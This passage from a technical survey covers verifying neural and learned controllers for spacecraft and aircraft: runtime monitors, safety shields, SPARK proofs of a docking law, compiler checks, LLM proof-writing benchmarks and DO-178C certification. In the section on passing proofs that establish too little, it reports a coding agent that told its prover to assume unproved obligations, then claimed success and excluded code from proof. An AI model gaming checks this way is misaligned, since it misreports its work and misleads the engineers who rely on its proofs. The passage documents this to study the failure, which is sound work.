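A certificate has to be valid everywhere, but a single flight passes through only a tiny part of the state space. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) therefore propose checking the certificate on board, only in the region the vehicle could reach next. With 100 grid points per variable, covering a four-variable space takes 100 million points, while a single path through it takes about 100. The saving is smaller in practice because the monitor must also check a region around the predicted path.

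The monitor must warn early enough for a backup controller to act. Suppose it observes the vehicle once a second, and the backup needs ten seconds to bring the vehicle to safety. Each check may take up to a second, and its result must stay valid for another second until the next one arrives. The check must therefore look 12 seconds ahead and finish within one. Henzinger and colleagues prove that a monitor with this timing warns while the backup still has the ten seconds it needs, provided that the monitor's prediction contains every state the vehicle could reach.

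In a satellite rendezvous, the method reportedly detected faulty certificates with little extra computation. But the monitor can only warn, so the vehicle still needs a safe fallback.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance allows an unproved controller to fly as long as a monitor can overrule it. The classic version is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) describes as a decision module that switches to a verified fallback near the edge of the safe envelope. Its three parts are a vehicle monitor, a switching condition and a backup controller. InnoCube's Safety Cage had the first two but no backup controller.

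The straight-line docking law can serve as a backup for a neural network that proposes the thrust. Under that law, a closing speed between zero and half the distance stays in that range at every later second. For each command the network proposes, the monitor calculates what the craft's distance and closing speed would be one second later. If the speed would still be in that range, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, it uses the backup's command.

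For example, a craft is 1 m from its target and closing at 0.4 m/s. If the network outputs an acceleration of 0.2 m/s² towards the target, one second later the craft would be 0.5 m away and closing at 0.6 m/s. The speed limit at that distance is 0.25 m/s (half the distance in metres), so the monitor rejects the command. The backup controller instead brakes at 0.12 m/s², which leaves the craft 0.66 m away and closing at 0.28 m/s. The monitor would have allowed the network to brake at 0.1 m/s², because the craft would then be 0.65 m away and closing at 0.30 m/s, which is within the limit.

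The craft is inside the safe set at every one of these one-second checks, whatever the network does, and the proof assumes nothing about the network. The method therefore works for a network of any size, and for one that changes in flight, such as a controller that learns online. This is the main advantage of run-time assurance over verifying networks.

A monitor can also correct a command instead of replacing it, usually by making the smallest change that keeps the vehicle safe. Engineers call such a monitor a safety filter, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) introduces the approach. The AutoResearch docking networks relied on such a filter.

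### Why the switch must come early

The docking monitor above checks each command before the thrusters carry it out. Many monitors instead track the vehicle's state and switch to a backup when it gets too close to a limit. These monitors have to allow for the distance the vehicle covers before the backup takes effect.

Suppose the deputy does not yet have permission to dock, so it must always be able to stop short of the target. It is closing at 0.6 m/s, and its thrusters can brake or accelerate it at 0.2 m/s². Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which is 0.9 m. A monitor that switched to braking at exactly 0.9 m from the target would need to react instantly.

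If the switch takes one second, the calculation has to allow for the network accelerating the craft towards the target throughout that second. The craft covers 0.7 m and reaches 0.8 m/s, then needs another 1.6 m to stop, so the monitor must switch at 2.3 m. With a two-second delay, the distance grows to 4.1 m. If the delay is one second but the thrusters brake at only half their expected strength, it is 3.9 m. Any error in the measured distance must be added to these figures.

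Switching early takes control away from the network in many situations that it would have handled well. At 1 m from the target, a craft that could start braking instantly could safely approach at 0.63 m/s. With the one-second delay, the monitor can permit only 0.29 m/s. A faster monitor therefore improves performance as well as safety.

The time it takes to run the network and the monitor is part of this delay, and space processors are slow. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) cites a 2025 study that measures this time for learned controllers with run-time assurance. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* cites work that compares kinds of run-time assurance on the docking task.

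### Shields in simulation

A shield is a monitor that blocks unsafe actions. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) tests one on a simulated Earth-observing satellite that switches between several modes of operation. The paper reports that in 1,000 simulated missions of up to ten orbits, the satellite always survived with the shield and always failed without it, typically because it ran out of power. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate with the shield is below 0.3% in missions like these, with 95% confidence.

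Because the satellite never survived without the shield, the test does not show how the shield would affect a competent controller. The shield's safety guarantee also covered only 59.6% of the states in its model. In another 20.4%, no available action could guarantee safety.

*Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) tests a more ambitious design, AMPLE-GNC, also in simulation. A language model with 360 million parameters translates an operator's instructions into a formal planning language. A second component screens the plan against constraints, and a learned controller flies the spacecraft and adapts to faults in thrusters or other actuators. A shield enforces nine rules written in linear temporal logic. The model checker Kind 2 verified that the shield's predictions are sound, but this proof does not cover the learned parts.

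The learned parts need supervision. The language model's output always has a valid form, but the planner could execute only 84% of the actions it produced. The model got 38% of instructions phrased in new ways exactly right, or 48% after further training on more varied phrasing. A shield can stop a misunderstood instruction from endangering the spacecraft, but it cannot detect that the operator wanted something else.

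The controller recovered in 97.8% of cases when an actuator pushed in the wrong direction, and in 94.4% when an actuator was too strong or too weak. The best classical adaptive controller recovered in 55% of the strength faults, and a standard controller that did not account for faults never recovered. These figures apply to faults within the range used in training. Outside that range, a retrained version recovered in 57 to 67% of cases, and using four times as much training data from inside the range made it worse.

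Shojaei found that a shield that puts the spacecraft into a safe hold and keeps it there can stop a controller that would have recovered by itself. After a fault, the controller needs time to work out what has changed, and the spacecraft may look out of control while it does. Shojaei therefore gives the controller a deadline for recovery and lets the shield wait while it adapts. With this change, the controller kept control 94.5% of the time, and the shield still caught the cases where the controller failed to recover.

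Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the deadline by using past runs to find a limit that a chosen share of similar runs will meet. The deadline is therefore reliable only to the extent that future faults resemble past ones. A controller with a very different fault might recover too late or never, so the spacecraft must still be able to reach safety when the deadline passes.

### What the monitor itself relies on

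Run-time assurance requires proofs about a few simpler parts rather than about the network, and a fault in any of those parts can make it fail.

The monitor has to calculate the vehicle's next state correctly. In the docking example, this takes a few lines of arithmetic, but a monitor that checks a neural certificate contains a whole verifier. The backup needs its own proof, covering every state in which the monitor might switch to it, and thrusters strong enough to carry out its commands. Within 1 m of the target, the docking backup never needs more than 0.2 m/s² of acceleration, but farther out it may need more than a small thruster can deliver.

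Sensor errors are harder to handle because the monitor and the network often share sensors. In the docking example, the monitor accepted a command that would bring the craft to 0.65 m and 0.30 m/s. If the sensor reads 10 cm too far, the craft is really at 0.55 m, where the speed limit (half the distance per second) is 0.275 m/s. The craft has then left the safe set even though the monitor worked correctly. Engineers can shrink the set to allow for a known error, but not for a sensor that fails completely. To handle that failure, the monitor needs an independent measurement or a backup that works without that sensor.

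Two copies of the same program do not provide that independence. *GURU* notes that in nuclear plants, the main concern for simultaneous failures is software faults shared by identical copies, and that the established defence is to use different designs. A monitor built from the same vehicle model as the network's training simulator can miss the same effects. On InnoCube, for instance, the simulation left out the delay before the reaction wheels responded, and a backup that used the same wheels would have faced the same delay.

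## From a proved design to the code that flies

The proofs about docking laws and backup controllers assume exact numbers and commands that take effect on time. A vehicle runs machine code on a processor that rounds numbers, limits their size and divides its time among several programs. A safe control law can therefore become an unsafe controller, and engineers need different tools to prevent this at each step from the design to the machine code.

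| Step | What can go wrong | What can rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Control law to source code | Wrong units, rounding, overflow, access outside an array | Proved contracts, static analysis, bounded model checking |
| Source code to machine code | Compiler errors, reordered arithmetic | A verified compiler, or a proof about each compiled program |
| Machine code to running system | Slow calculations, delays from other tasks | Timing and scheduling analysis |

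### One line of a docking controller

The straight-line docking law sets the acceleration towards the target to 0.2 times the distance minus 0.8 times the closing speed. Suppose a programmer stores all three quantities as whole numbers, counting lengths in tenths of a millimetre, on a processor with 16-bit arithmetic. The largest number it can hold is 32,767. In SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for formal verification, the law might look like this:

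```ada
function Command (D, S : Integer_16) return Integer_16 is
  ((2 * D - 8 * S) / 10)
with
  Pre  => D in 0 .. 20_000 and S in 0 .. D / 2,
  Post => abs (10 * Wide (Command'Result)
               - (2 * Wide (D) - 8 * Wide (S))) < 10;
```

`Pre` is the precondition, which any code that calls the function must satisfy. It requires the distance D to be at most 2 m and the closing speed S to be at most half the distance, as in the safe set found by hand. `Post` is the postcondition, which requires the function to then return a command within 0.1 mm/s² of the exact law. `Wide` converts a number to 32 bits so that the contract itself cannot overflow.

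SPARK's verification tool, GNATprove, translates such a program into proof obligations and passes them to automated provers, as *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK* (2025) explains. The tool has to prove the postcondition and that no operation can fail at run time. For `2 * D`, the obligation is that if D is between 0 and 20,000, twice D is at most 32,767. This is false, and the smallest counterexample is D = 16,384, a distance of about 1.64 m. The product `8 * S` can also overflow, at closing speeds of 0.41 m/s and above.

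A test from rest at 1.2 m would miss both errors, because neither product exceeds 24,000 on that approach. From 1.7 m, `2 * D` should be 34,000. If the processor keeps only the lowest 16 bits, it gets −31,536, and the command becomes −0.32 m/s² instead of 0.34 m/s². The deputy then accelerates away from the target. If the program checks for overflow as it runs, it raises an error instead, and the controller stops unless the code handles it.

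The repair is to convert D and S to 32 bits before multiplying. The expression in brackets then stays between −40,000 and 40,000, the final command fits into 16 bits, and every obligation is true.

The repaired function still differs from the proved law because integer division discards the fraction. Suppose D is 1,002 and S is 501, exactly half the distance. The law gives −200.4, but the function returns −200, so the deputy brakes slightly too little. One second later it is 601 units away and closing at 301, which is more than half the distance (300.5), so it has left the safe set. This does no harm here because the speed limit has a margin of 0.2 m/s, but the safety proof no longer applies as written.

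Always rounding down makes the deputy brake slightly harder and keeps it in the set. The engineer can enforce this by also requiring in the postcondition that ten times the result never exceeds 2D − 8S. The original division then fails the proof. The first postcondition allowed errors in both directions, but the safety argument can tolerate only downward ones.

### Other checks on source code

A static analyser can find the overflow without a postcondition. Given the input ranges, it calculates that `2 * D` lies between 0 and 40,000 and issues a warning. But a simple analyser tracks D and S separately and does not account for the fact that S is at most half of D. For the repaired function, it would put the expression in brackets between −80,000 and 40,000, although the true minimum is −40,000. The result still fits after the division, so the analyser raises no false alarm here.

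The analyser checks for memory errors in much the same way. When a program reads from a table of ten gains, the analyser calculates the range of the index and warns if the index could fall outside the table.

A bounded model checker would also find the overflow, and because the function has no loop, a single pass covers it completely. But the whole controller runs again every second, and some errors take a long time to appear. A 16-bit counter that starts at zero and adds one each second overflows after 32,768 seconds, or 9.1 hours. A bounded check of 100 cycles would not reach that point. A proof by invariant would fail immediately, because it would have to show that the counter stays in range at every cycle.

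A unit error can pass all of these checks. If the navigation software supplies millimetres, a distance of 1.2 m arrives as 1,200, which `Command` treats as 12 cm. That value satisfies the precondition, so the function returns the correct command for 12 cm instead of the one for 1.2 m. Ada lets programmers give each unit its own type, so that the compiler rejects a call that mixes them. This works only if someone has labelled the raw sensor value with the correct unit.

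### Comparing generated flight monitors with their specifications

Next, the code can be compiled with a verified compiler such as CompCert. The alternative is translation validation, which leaves the compiler unproved and checks each compiled program against its source code.

*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) applies translation validation to Copilot, a language NASA uses to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. An engineer describes a monitor as operations on streams of sensor values, and the Copilot compiler generates C code. The paper's tool, CopilotVerifier, then tries to prove that the C code and the Copilot description give the same outputs for the same inputs. It also checks either that the C code cannot crash or that it crashes only where the original does.

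One small example checked with CopilotVerifier is a thermostat program that averages the last five temperatures. It turns the heating on below 18 °C and off above 21 °C. The Copilot version describes an endless stream of temperatures, while the C version stores five numbers and overwrites the oldest. CopilotVerifier compares the two by bisimulation, which works like induction. It first proves that the five starting values match. It then assumes that the versions match at an arbitrary moment and proves that they still match after one more reading, and that both switch the heating in the same cases. The argument therefore covers a run of any length. This step takes 44 small proofs, 30 of which concern whether the program stays within its five-number array.

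When the researchers ran the tool on Copilot's own test examples, they found several defects in the Copilot compiler. Some generated programs accessed memory unsafely, some were incorrect in other ways, and some operations had different meanings in Copilot and in C. The sign function, for instance, should return 0 for an input of 0, but the generated C returned 1. A monitor that used the sign of the vertical speed to recognise level flight would have failed to detect level flight. The developers have fixed all these defects.

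CopilotVerifier also checks for overflow, because C does not define the result when a signed addition overflows. Before adding 42 to a signed 32-bit number, the program must ensure the number is below 2,147,483,606. The paper prints a limit ten higher, which is presumably a slip in the text and not in the tool, but it shows how easily people get such limits wrong by hand.

NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones with monitors checked this way. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The researchers also verified a monitor that warns when two aircraft come too close, and its main proof took less than a second.

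These proofs cover the output of Clang, an ordinary C compiler, with optimization turned off. If engineers turn optimization on for the flight version, they have to trust Clang to optimize correctly. By default, CopilotVerifier treats each floating-point operation as an unknown function, so it can confirm that the Copilot version and the compiled code apply the same operations in the same order, but not that the result is accurate. It can also reject correct code, for example when Clang calculates 150 ÷ 255 in advance and the Copilot version does not.

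Scott and colleagues accepted these limits because they could not spend the years it takes to build a verified compiler. They finished their tool, which has 1,854 lines of code, in just under a year. The defects it found show that even a compiler for a small, restricted language benefits from such a check.

For some controllers, proof can extend from the design to the executable. Jain and colleagues cite VeriPhy, a 2018 tool that turns a verified model of a vehicle and its controller into a verified executable. Their own docking proofs do not cover source code or compilation.

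### Commands that arrive late

The docking proof assumes that each command takes effect at the moment of measurement. If every command arrives one second late, the same control law is unsafe. From rest at 1.2 m, the deputy stays still for a second and then accelerates for too long. Four seconds after the first measurement, it is 0.23 m from the target and closing at 0.50 m/s, where the limit is 0.31 m/s. The function `Command` would still satisfy its contract, which has no timing requirement.

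Timing analysis calculates an upper limit on how long a program can run. The analysis tool works on machine code, because the compiler determines which instructions the processor runs. It finds the slowest path through the program by adding up the longest time each instruction could take. Every loop must have a known maximum number of repetitions. An instruction's time can vary greatly, depending for example on whether its data are already in the processor's fast memory. The tool has to assume the slow case unless it can rule it out, so its limit may be well above any time engineers measure. Measurements alone can be too low, because tests may never run the slowest path.

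Engineers also have to account for other tasks on the same processor. Suppose the control task needs 40 ms and has a deadline of 80 ms, and a communications task with higher priority takes 30 ms in every 50 ms. If both become ready together, communications runs first, control gets 20 ms, communications runs again, and control finishes after 100 ms, which is too late. If control had become ready just after the first communications run, it would have finished in 70 ms, so a test might not reveal the problem.

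For the drone monitors at Langley, the evidence about time and memory came from randomized tests and measurement tools, not from the bisimulation proof.

### How well language models write proved programs

Finding invariants and writing proofs used to take so much expert time that few projects attempted it. Language models have changed this quickly. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) reported that off-the-shelf models could turn a formal specification into proved code in 27% of cases in Lean, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and 82% in Dafny (a language with automatic proof built in). It also reported 96% for simpler Dafny tasks. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the 96% figure combined the successes of all the models, and the best single model reached about 89%.

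*VeriContest* (May 2026) introduced a benchmark of about a thousand competitive-programming problems in Rust. The best model proved 13.82% of the supplied programs correct. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, had proofs for all of them. They translated the programs and specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved every one. For each theorem, the model had three hours and could submit up to 40 proofs, with unlimited trial runs of Lean between submissions. It succeeded with the first submission on 71% of the theorems and never needed more than seven. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

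The two results are not directly comparable because the May test allowed one answer in Verus, while the later experiment used Lean and let the model correct its mistakes. But better models account for much of the gain. On a sample of ten theorems, with the same tools and up to ten submissions per attempt, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 of its attempts, while Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each proved all ten theorems at every reasoning setting. Serbanuta and colleagues also tried Opus 5.5 in Verus on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and it failed on one. They work for the company that makes the Lean-based tool, so an independent replication would be useful.

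The best systems still fail at harder tasks. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover built around Claude Fable 5 that settled all 189 tasks in VERINA, an established benchmark, by proving or disproving each statement. The researchers then generated harder statements about Rust programs, whose proofs have to deal with limited number sizes, loops and possible failures, much as a proof of `Command` does. With 30 minutes for each statement, the system proved 1,054 of 2,000 (52.7%). The researchers had asked for some statements that were meant to be false, so even a perfect prover might not reach 100%.

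Size is another obstacle. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write both the code and the proofs for 43 multi-module software projects. The best agent completed 27, and ten were not completed by any agent. The agents tended to prove each property separately, although the hardest projects needed a shared library of intermediate results.

There is much less evidence about control software. Jain and colleagues removed two parts of a Lean proof about a controller with limited thrust and asked a language model to restore them from a written plan. All four attempts at one part failed when the model was not given a key algebraic identity. Once it was given the identity, the model proved both parts on the first attempt, in about a minute and a half each. It is unclear why this helped, because the model had already stated the identity correctly in two of the failed attempts.

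In most of these experiments, the model received a correct specification. Results are far worse when it has to write the specification itself. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write the specification, program and proof from the English descriptions of 687 VeriContest problems. With ten attempts per problem, 7.8% of the attempts succeeded. A newer model would probably do better, but this task is much closer than the earlier ones to what a flight software team would need.

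*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness on 500 reported bugs in real Python projects. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85% of them unaided and 95% when given a correct formal specification. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than unaided. Only 56% of those specifications passed an audit, and the rest typically constrained only part of the required behaviour. Tests were not a reliable substitute, since about a quarter of the fixes that passed every test still had counterexamples.

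### Passing proofs that establish too little

A contract can be so weak that a useless program satisfies it. If the postcondition of `Command` said only that the result lies between −4,000 and 4,000, a function that always returned 0 would satisfy it, but the deputy would never start its approach from rest or brake once moving.

Vempaty and colleagues measured how often programs pass verification without any proof that they do what they are meant to do. They repeated an earlier team's method with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, with ten attempts at each. The Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separate specification. The example in the method's prompt also had no postcondition, so these figures don't measure how well the model could write contracts.

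The researchers' own system rejects code unless at least one of its postconditions refers to the specification, but this check doesn't ensure that the specification is right. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it. On two sets of Rust problems, 11% and 15% of the system's proved programs failed hidden tests.

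Unproved assumptions can also make a proof worthless. In `Command`, a programmer could tell GNATprove to assume that D is at most 16,383 and S at most 4,095. GNATprove would then stop warning about overflows that could still happen. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a coding agent that told GNATprove to assume some obligations it could not prove in a SPARK program, then reported success. When Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded code from the proof in many places. An automatic ban on exclusions would not work, because some code, such as code for network input, cannot be written in SPARK.

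Other assumptions are legitimate, but somebody still has to justify them. CopilotVerifier cannot prove that adding 1 to a sensor value is safe unless the user states that the value is always below the maximum. Each proof in *SWE-Proof* assumes certain properties of the existing functions that the new code calls. *SWE-Proof* tests these assumptions on many inputs and rejects any that fails once. This catches many mistakes, but an assumption that passes every test may still be false.

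A correct program can be too slow to use. *Djinnlang* (2026) reports that two models wrote proved programs from the same three specifications. GPT-6 Astra finished in 33 minutes for about $47, while Claude Fable 5.1 took 21 hours and $1,026. But GPT-6 Astra's programs were up to about 400 times slower, and two of them could not finish their workloads in a reasonable time before optimization. The specifications did not limit running time, so the slow programs satisfied them.

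### Defects that survived 49,280 proofs

Philipp's project shows where defects can remain after a large amount of verification. The agents used GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8 to write security software in SPARK, including encryption routines and network protocols. GNATprove proved 49,280 obligations across about 78,000 lines, a small part of them human-written, and real defects remained:

- **A wrong specification.** One encryption routine always packed two bits into each number. That is correct for the smallest key size but not for the larger ones. Standard test data for the larger sizes exposed the error.
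- **A missing property.** The agent swapped two fields when calculating a session key for SSH, a protocol for secure remote access. No contract covered their order. The connection appeared to work until the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with an independent SSH program.

Neither defect came from a mistake in a proof. For most of the modules, the agents had proved only that run-time errors such as overflow could not occur, not that the code computed the right result. Other people had written the test data and the independent SSH program, so these did not repeat the agent's misunderstandings and exposed the defects.

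Philipp estimates that the agents needed 20 to 40 times less human time than verification by hand. He bases this on a single comparison of about six hours of supervision with six weeks of work by a junior developer, and calls the figure illustrative. The software was not for flight control, but SPARK is also used in avionics, and a swapped field or an unstated requirement could occur there just as easily.

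These results are a useful standard for judging commercial claims. AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, advertises GNAT Foundry, a product that combines AI code generation with SPARK proofs. In November 2026, AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* claimed that the product "proves every line". That could mean that no line can cause a run-time error, or that every function meets its requirement, which is a much stronger claim. To know which is meant, a customer would need to see the contracts, the assumptions and a list of any code excluded from the proof.

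### Errors in the checker

A checker can also be wrong. Jain and colleagues ran four adversarial reviews of their docking pipeline, using language-model agents told to attack it. The reviews confirmed the mathematics of the certificates but found the two defects described earlier: a docking bound that was one step too low, and an audit, since replaced, that accepted a false proof.

The first defect came from calculating the number of steps with rounded logarithms. If the true quotient of the logarithms is slightly above 10,000, a tiny rounding error can bring it down to exactly 10,000, and rounding up then gives 10,000 steps instead of 10,001. The formula was correct, and most inputs would have given the right answer.

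Neither defect was in Lean's kernel. A kernel can be reliable while the software around it gives it the wrong theorem or misreports its result. Serbanuta and colleagues guard against this by letting the model fill in only the proof. The theorem must match the original file byte for byte, and the proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms. In the main experiment, they also rechecked every accepted proof in a fresh copy of the project.

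Ye and colleagues also let agents challenge the benchmark by submitting a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that the reference program is wrong. These proofs exposed several errors that manual review had missed. Established benchmarks contain such errors too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) counted 183 VERINA entries as correct, six fewer than the 189 tasks that Ganguly and colleagues later settled by proof or refutation.

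The translation into the proof language is harder to check. The VeriContest theorems are about Lean translations of the Rust programs. Serbanuta and colleagues ran the translated programs for 105 of the problems on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched the original. These tests are good evidence that the translation is accurate, but they would miss an error in handling a rare overflow that none of the cases triggered. Lean could then correctly prove a theorem about a program that behaves differently from the one on the vehicle.

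## What regulators accept and what the check costs

Even with a correct proof about the right program, developers of civil aircraft software need permission to fly it. An authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has to approve the software as part of the aircraft, and it examines both what the software does and how the developers wrote and checked it.

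### How authorities approve airborne software

Nearly all developers of civil airborne software follow DO-178C, which the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE completed in 2011. The FAA recognises it as one acceptable way to show that software meets the airworthiness regulations, but does not require it.

Engineers first work out the worst effect a software failure could have. That effect determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developers must meet.

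| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries among the passengers | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a significantly smaller safety margin | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience or a change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

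A typical objective is that the source code complies with its detailed requirements. The developers choose how to show this and must document what they did. Independence means that someone other than an item's author verifies it, though a tool can also do this.

DO-178C also requires traceability, meaning documented links in both directions between requirements, code and tests. For example, a high-level requirement might be that the autopilot must disengage within two seconds of a sensor fault. A low-level requirement, detailed enough to code from, might be that a function running ten times a second counts the steps since the fault and switches the autopilot off by the twentieth. The links connect the high-level requirement to the low-level one, and the low-level one to particular lines of code, test cases and results.

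The links from code back to requirements are especially useful for generated software. Suppose a language model adds a line that re-engages the autopilot when the fault clears. If the contract covers only disengagement, the proof still succeeds. But the extra line does not trace to any requirement, so the developers must delete it or write a requirement for it and have the safety engineers assess that requirement.

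### What a proof can replace

The DO-333 supplement explains how developers can use formal methods to meet the objectives of DO-178C. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, the method must be sound, and the developers must state and justify every assumption. A proof can then replace many reviews of the requirements, design and source code, as well as some tests.

Tests of the compiled program are harder to replace because most proofs concern source code. Developers can apply a source-code proof to the compiled program if they show that compilation preserves the proved property. They can do this by using a verified compiler or by proving that the compiled program matches its source. Otherwise, they still have to test the compiled program against its low-level requirements.

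A proof does not run any code, so developers who replace tests with proofs cannot show coverage by measuring which lines ran. They have to show instead that the proofs cover every requirement in full, that the requirements leave no behaviour unspecified, and that the code contains no unreachable parts or unintended data flows. A contract that only keeps the output within a range would not be enough, because it would leave most of the function's behaviour unspecified.

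Some tests must always run on the target computer, the type used in flight. A proof about the autopilot function would not reveal that the software reads the fault flag from the wrong memory address, or that another task interrupts it halfway through an update.

### Which tools need qualification

Developers must qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. A companion document, DO-330, sets out five levels of qualification. The strictest applies to a tool that generates level A software, because the tool could insert an error into the aircraft's software. A checker can miss an error but cannot insert one, so it needs one of the two lowest levels. It needs the higher of the two if developers of level A or B software also rely on its result to skip another activity.

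A language model cannot realistically meet the strictest qualification level, so developers have to verify everything it produces and qualify the checker instead of the model. A qualification covers one version of a tool, used in a stated way, so upgrading a tool mid-project can mean more work. If the prover outputs a proof that a small, stable program can check, developers need to qualify only that program and can change the prover freely.

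EASA (2026) takes a similar position on AI-based tools in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities. Such a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The paper describes EASA's approach but is not a rule.

### One generated function at level A

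Suppose a language model writes the autopilot function in SPARK, and the safety assessment assigns it level A. The gate accepts the function because GNATprove has proved that it meets its contract. The table compares this proof with the main evidence an authority would expect.

| Evidence needed | What the gate supplies | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement is right | Nothing | Review by people who did not write it |
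| The contract matches the requirement | A proof, if the requirement is also a formula | Otherwise, an independent review |
| The source code meets the contract | A proof | Qualification of the prover |
| The code cannot fail while running | A proof that no overflow or invalid array access occurs | Limits on running time and memory |
| The compiled program meets the contract | Nothing by itself | Evidence about the compiler, or tests |
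| The checks cover all the code | Proofs of the stated properties | Evidence that nothing is unspecified, unreachable or unintended |
| The program works on the flight computer | Nothing | Tests on that computer |
| The process was under control | A record of the proof | Plans, trace links, version control and problem reports |

At level A, developers must also verify any machine code the compiler adds that they cannot trace to a line of source code.

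The gate helps most with checking whether the source code meets its contract, which would otherwise take many unit tests. It helps least at the start of the process, when people have to decide what the function should do, and at the end, when they have to test the finished system.

Independence is a further problem if the model that wrote the code also wrote the contract. DO-178C was written before anyone had to decide whether a second language model counts as an independent reviewer. Even if an authority accepted a second model, both models could misread a requirement in the same way, so a human review of the contract would be much better evidence.

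### How spacecraft rules differ

NASA sets its own software rules, in a document called NPR 7150.2, and no outside authority certifies the software of its science missions the way the FAA certifies an airliner's. The 2022 edition requires projects to achieve modified condition/decision coverage for all safety-critical software and to verify automatically generated source code by the same standards as handwritten code. A project can ask for relief from a requirement, and NASA's own technical authorities approve or refuse the request.

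European missions generally use the ECSS standards, which become binding through the contract between customer and supplier. The standards also classify software by the consequences of failure, so a controller that docks with a crewed station would face much stricter requirements than one that points a small research satellite. This helps explain how a neural network could control InnoCube in orbit before regulators had agreed how to approve one for an airliner.

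### AI as a design tool

The existing rules apply to the autopilot function written by the language model, because the function is ordinary code and the model does not run on the aircraft. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, makes companies responsible for their products and for showing compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created".

The roadmap also describes language models as a promising way to write and test software and trace requirements, perhaps with more assurance than manual work provides. It warns that the models can invent material or break rules they should follow, and lists research on these problems as a high priority. The FAA planned to draft a policy statement by the end of 2024 asking applicants to disclose their use of AI in aircraft systems and in writing documents. The roadmap is a plan and creates no new requirements.

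The FAA notice *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) applies only to the agency's own employees and contractors, not to code that a manufacturer submits for approval, and its cancellation date was 23 March 2026. *BWB and AI* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy JDA Solutions, states that no FAA rule or advisory circular covers AI-based aircraft design under the airworthiness regulations for airliners. A blog post is weak evidence of what a regulator has issued, but its claim is consistent with the roadmap's approach of applying the existing rules to whatever the AI produced.

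*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, shows that EASA handles AI-based tools separately from its main rulemaking on AI. A company that wants to use a language model to write code in 2026 therefore has general principles from both authorities, but its firmest guidance is still DO-178C and its supplements.

### AI that runs in flight

A neural network that flies the aircraft is harder to approve because it breaks traceability. As the FAA explains, an engineer cannot derive thousands of trained weights from a higher-level requirement or justify each one. The code that evaluates the network is conventional software, which developers can trace to a description of the network but no further.

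The FAA distinguishes between "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. Developers can assess a learned system before it flies and must assess each new version. The FAA thought agreed methods for learned systems in highly critical roles might be possible in three to five years, between 2027 and 2029. It expected methods for learning systems, which would include the docking algorithm that adjusts its own gains, to remain a research topic for more than three years.

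The roadmap also lists formal methods and run-time assurance as research topics. Its discussion of run-time assurance raises the awkward question of why a backup controller that can guarantee safety is not the main controller. The usual reason is performance. The docking backup, for example, is safe but slower than a good network. A designer would have to show that the better performance justifies the extra complexity.

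Regulators already accept some machine-generated decision logic. The FAA cites the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, whose table of advice is fixed before flight, as an existing use of machine learning.

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing the industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its publication date has slipped repeatedly. EUROCAE once listed a target of 31 December 2025. In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate report, due in mid-2027, will cover what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, the method used to train many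 of the docking networks.

EASA's rules are also unfinished. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. The specifications cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned to issue this proposal in 2026. EASA had not done so as of September.

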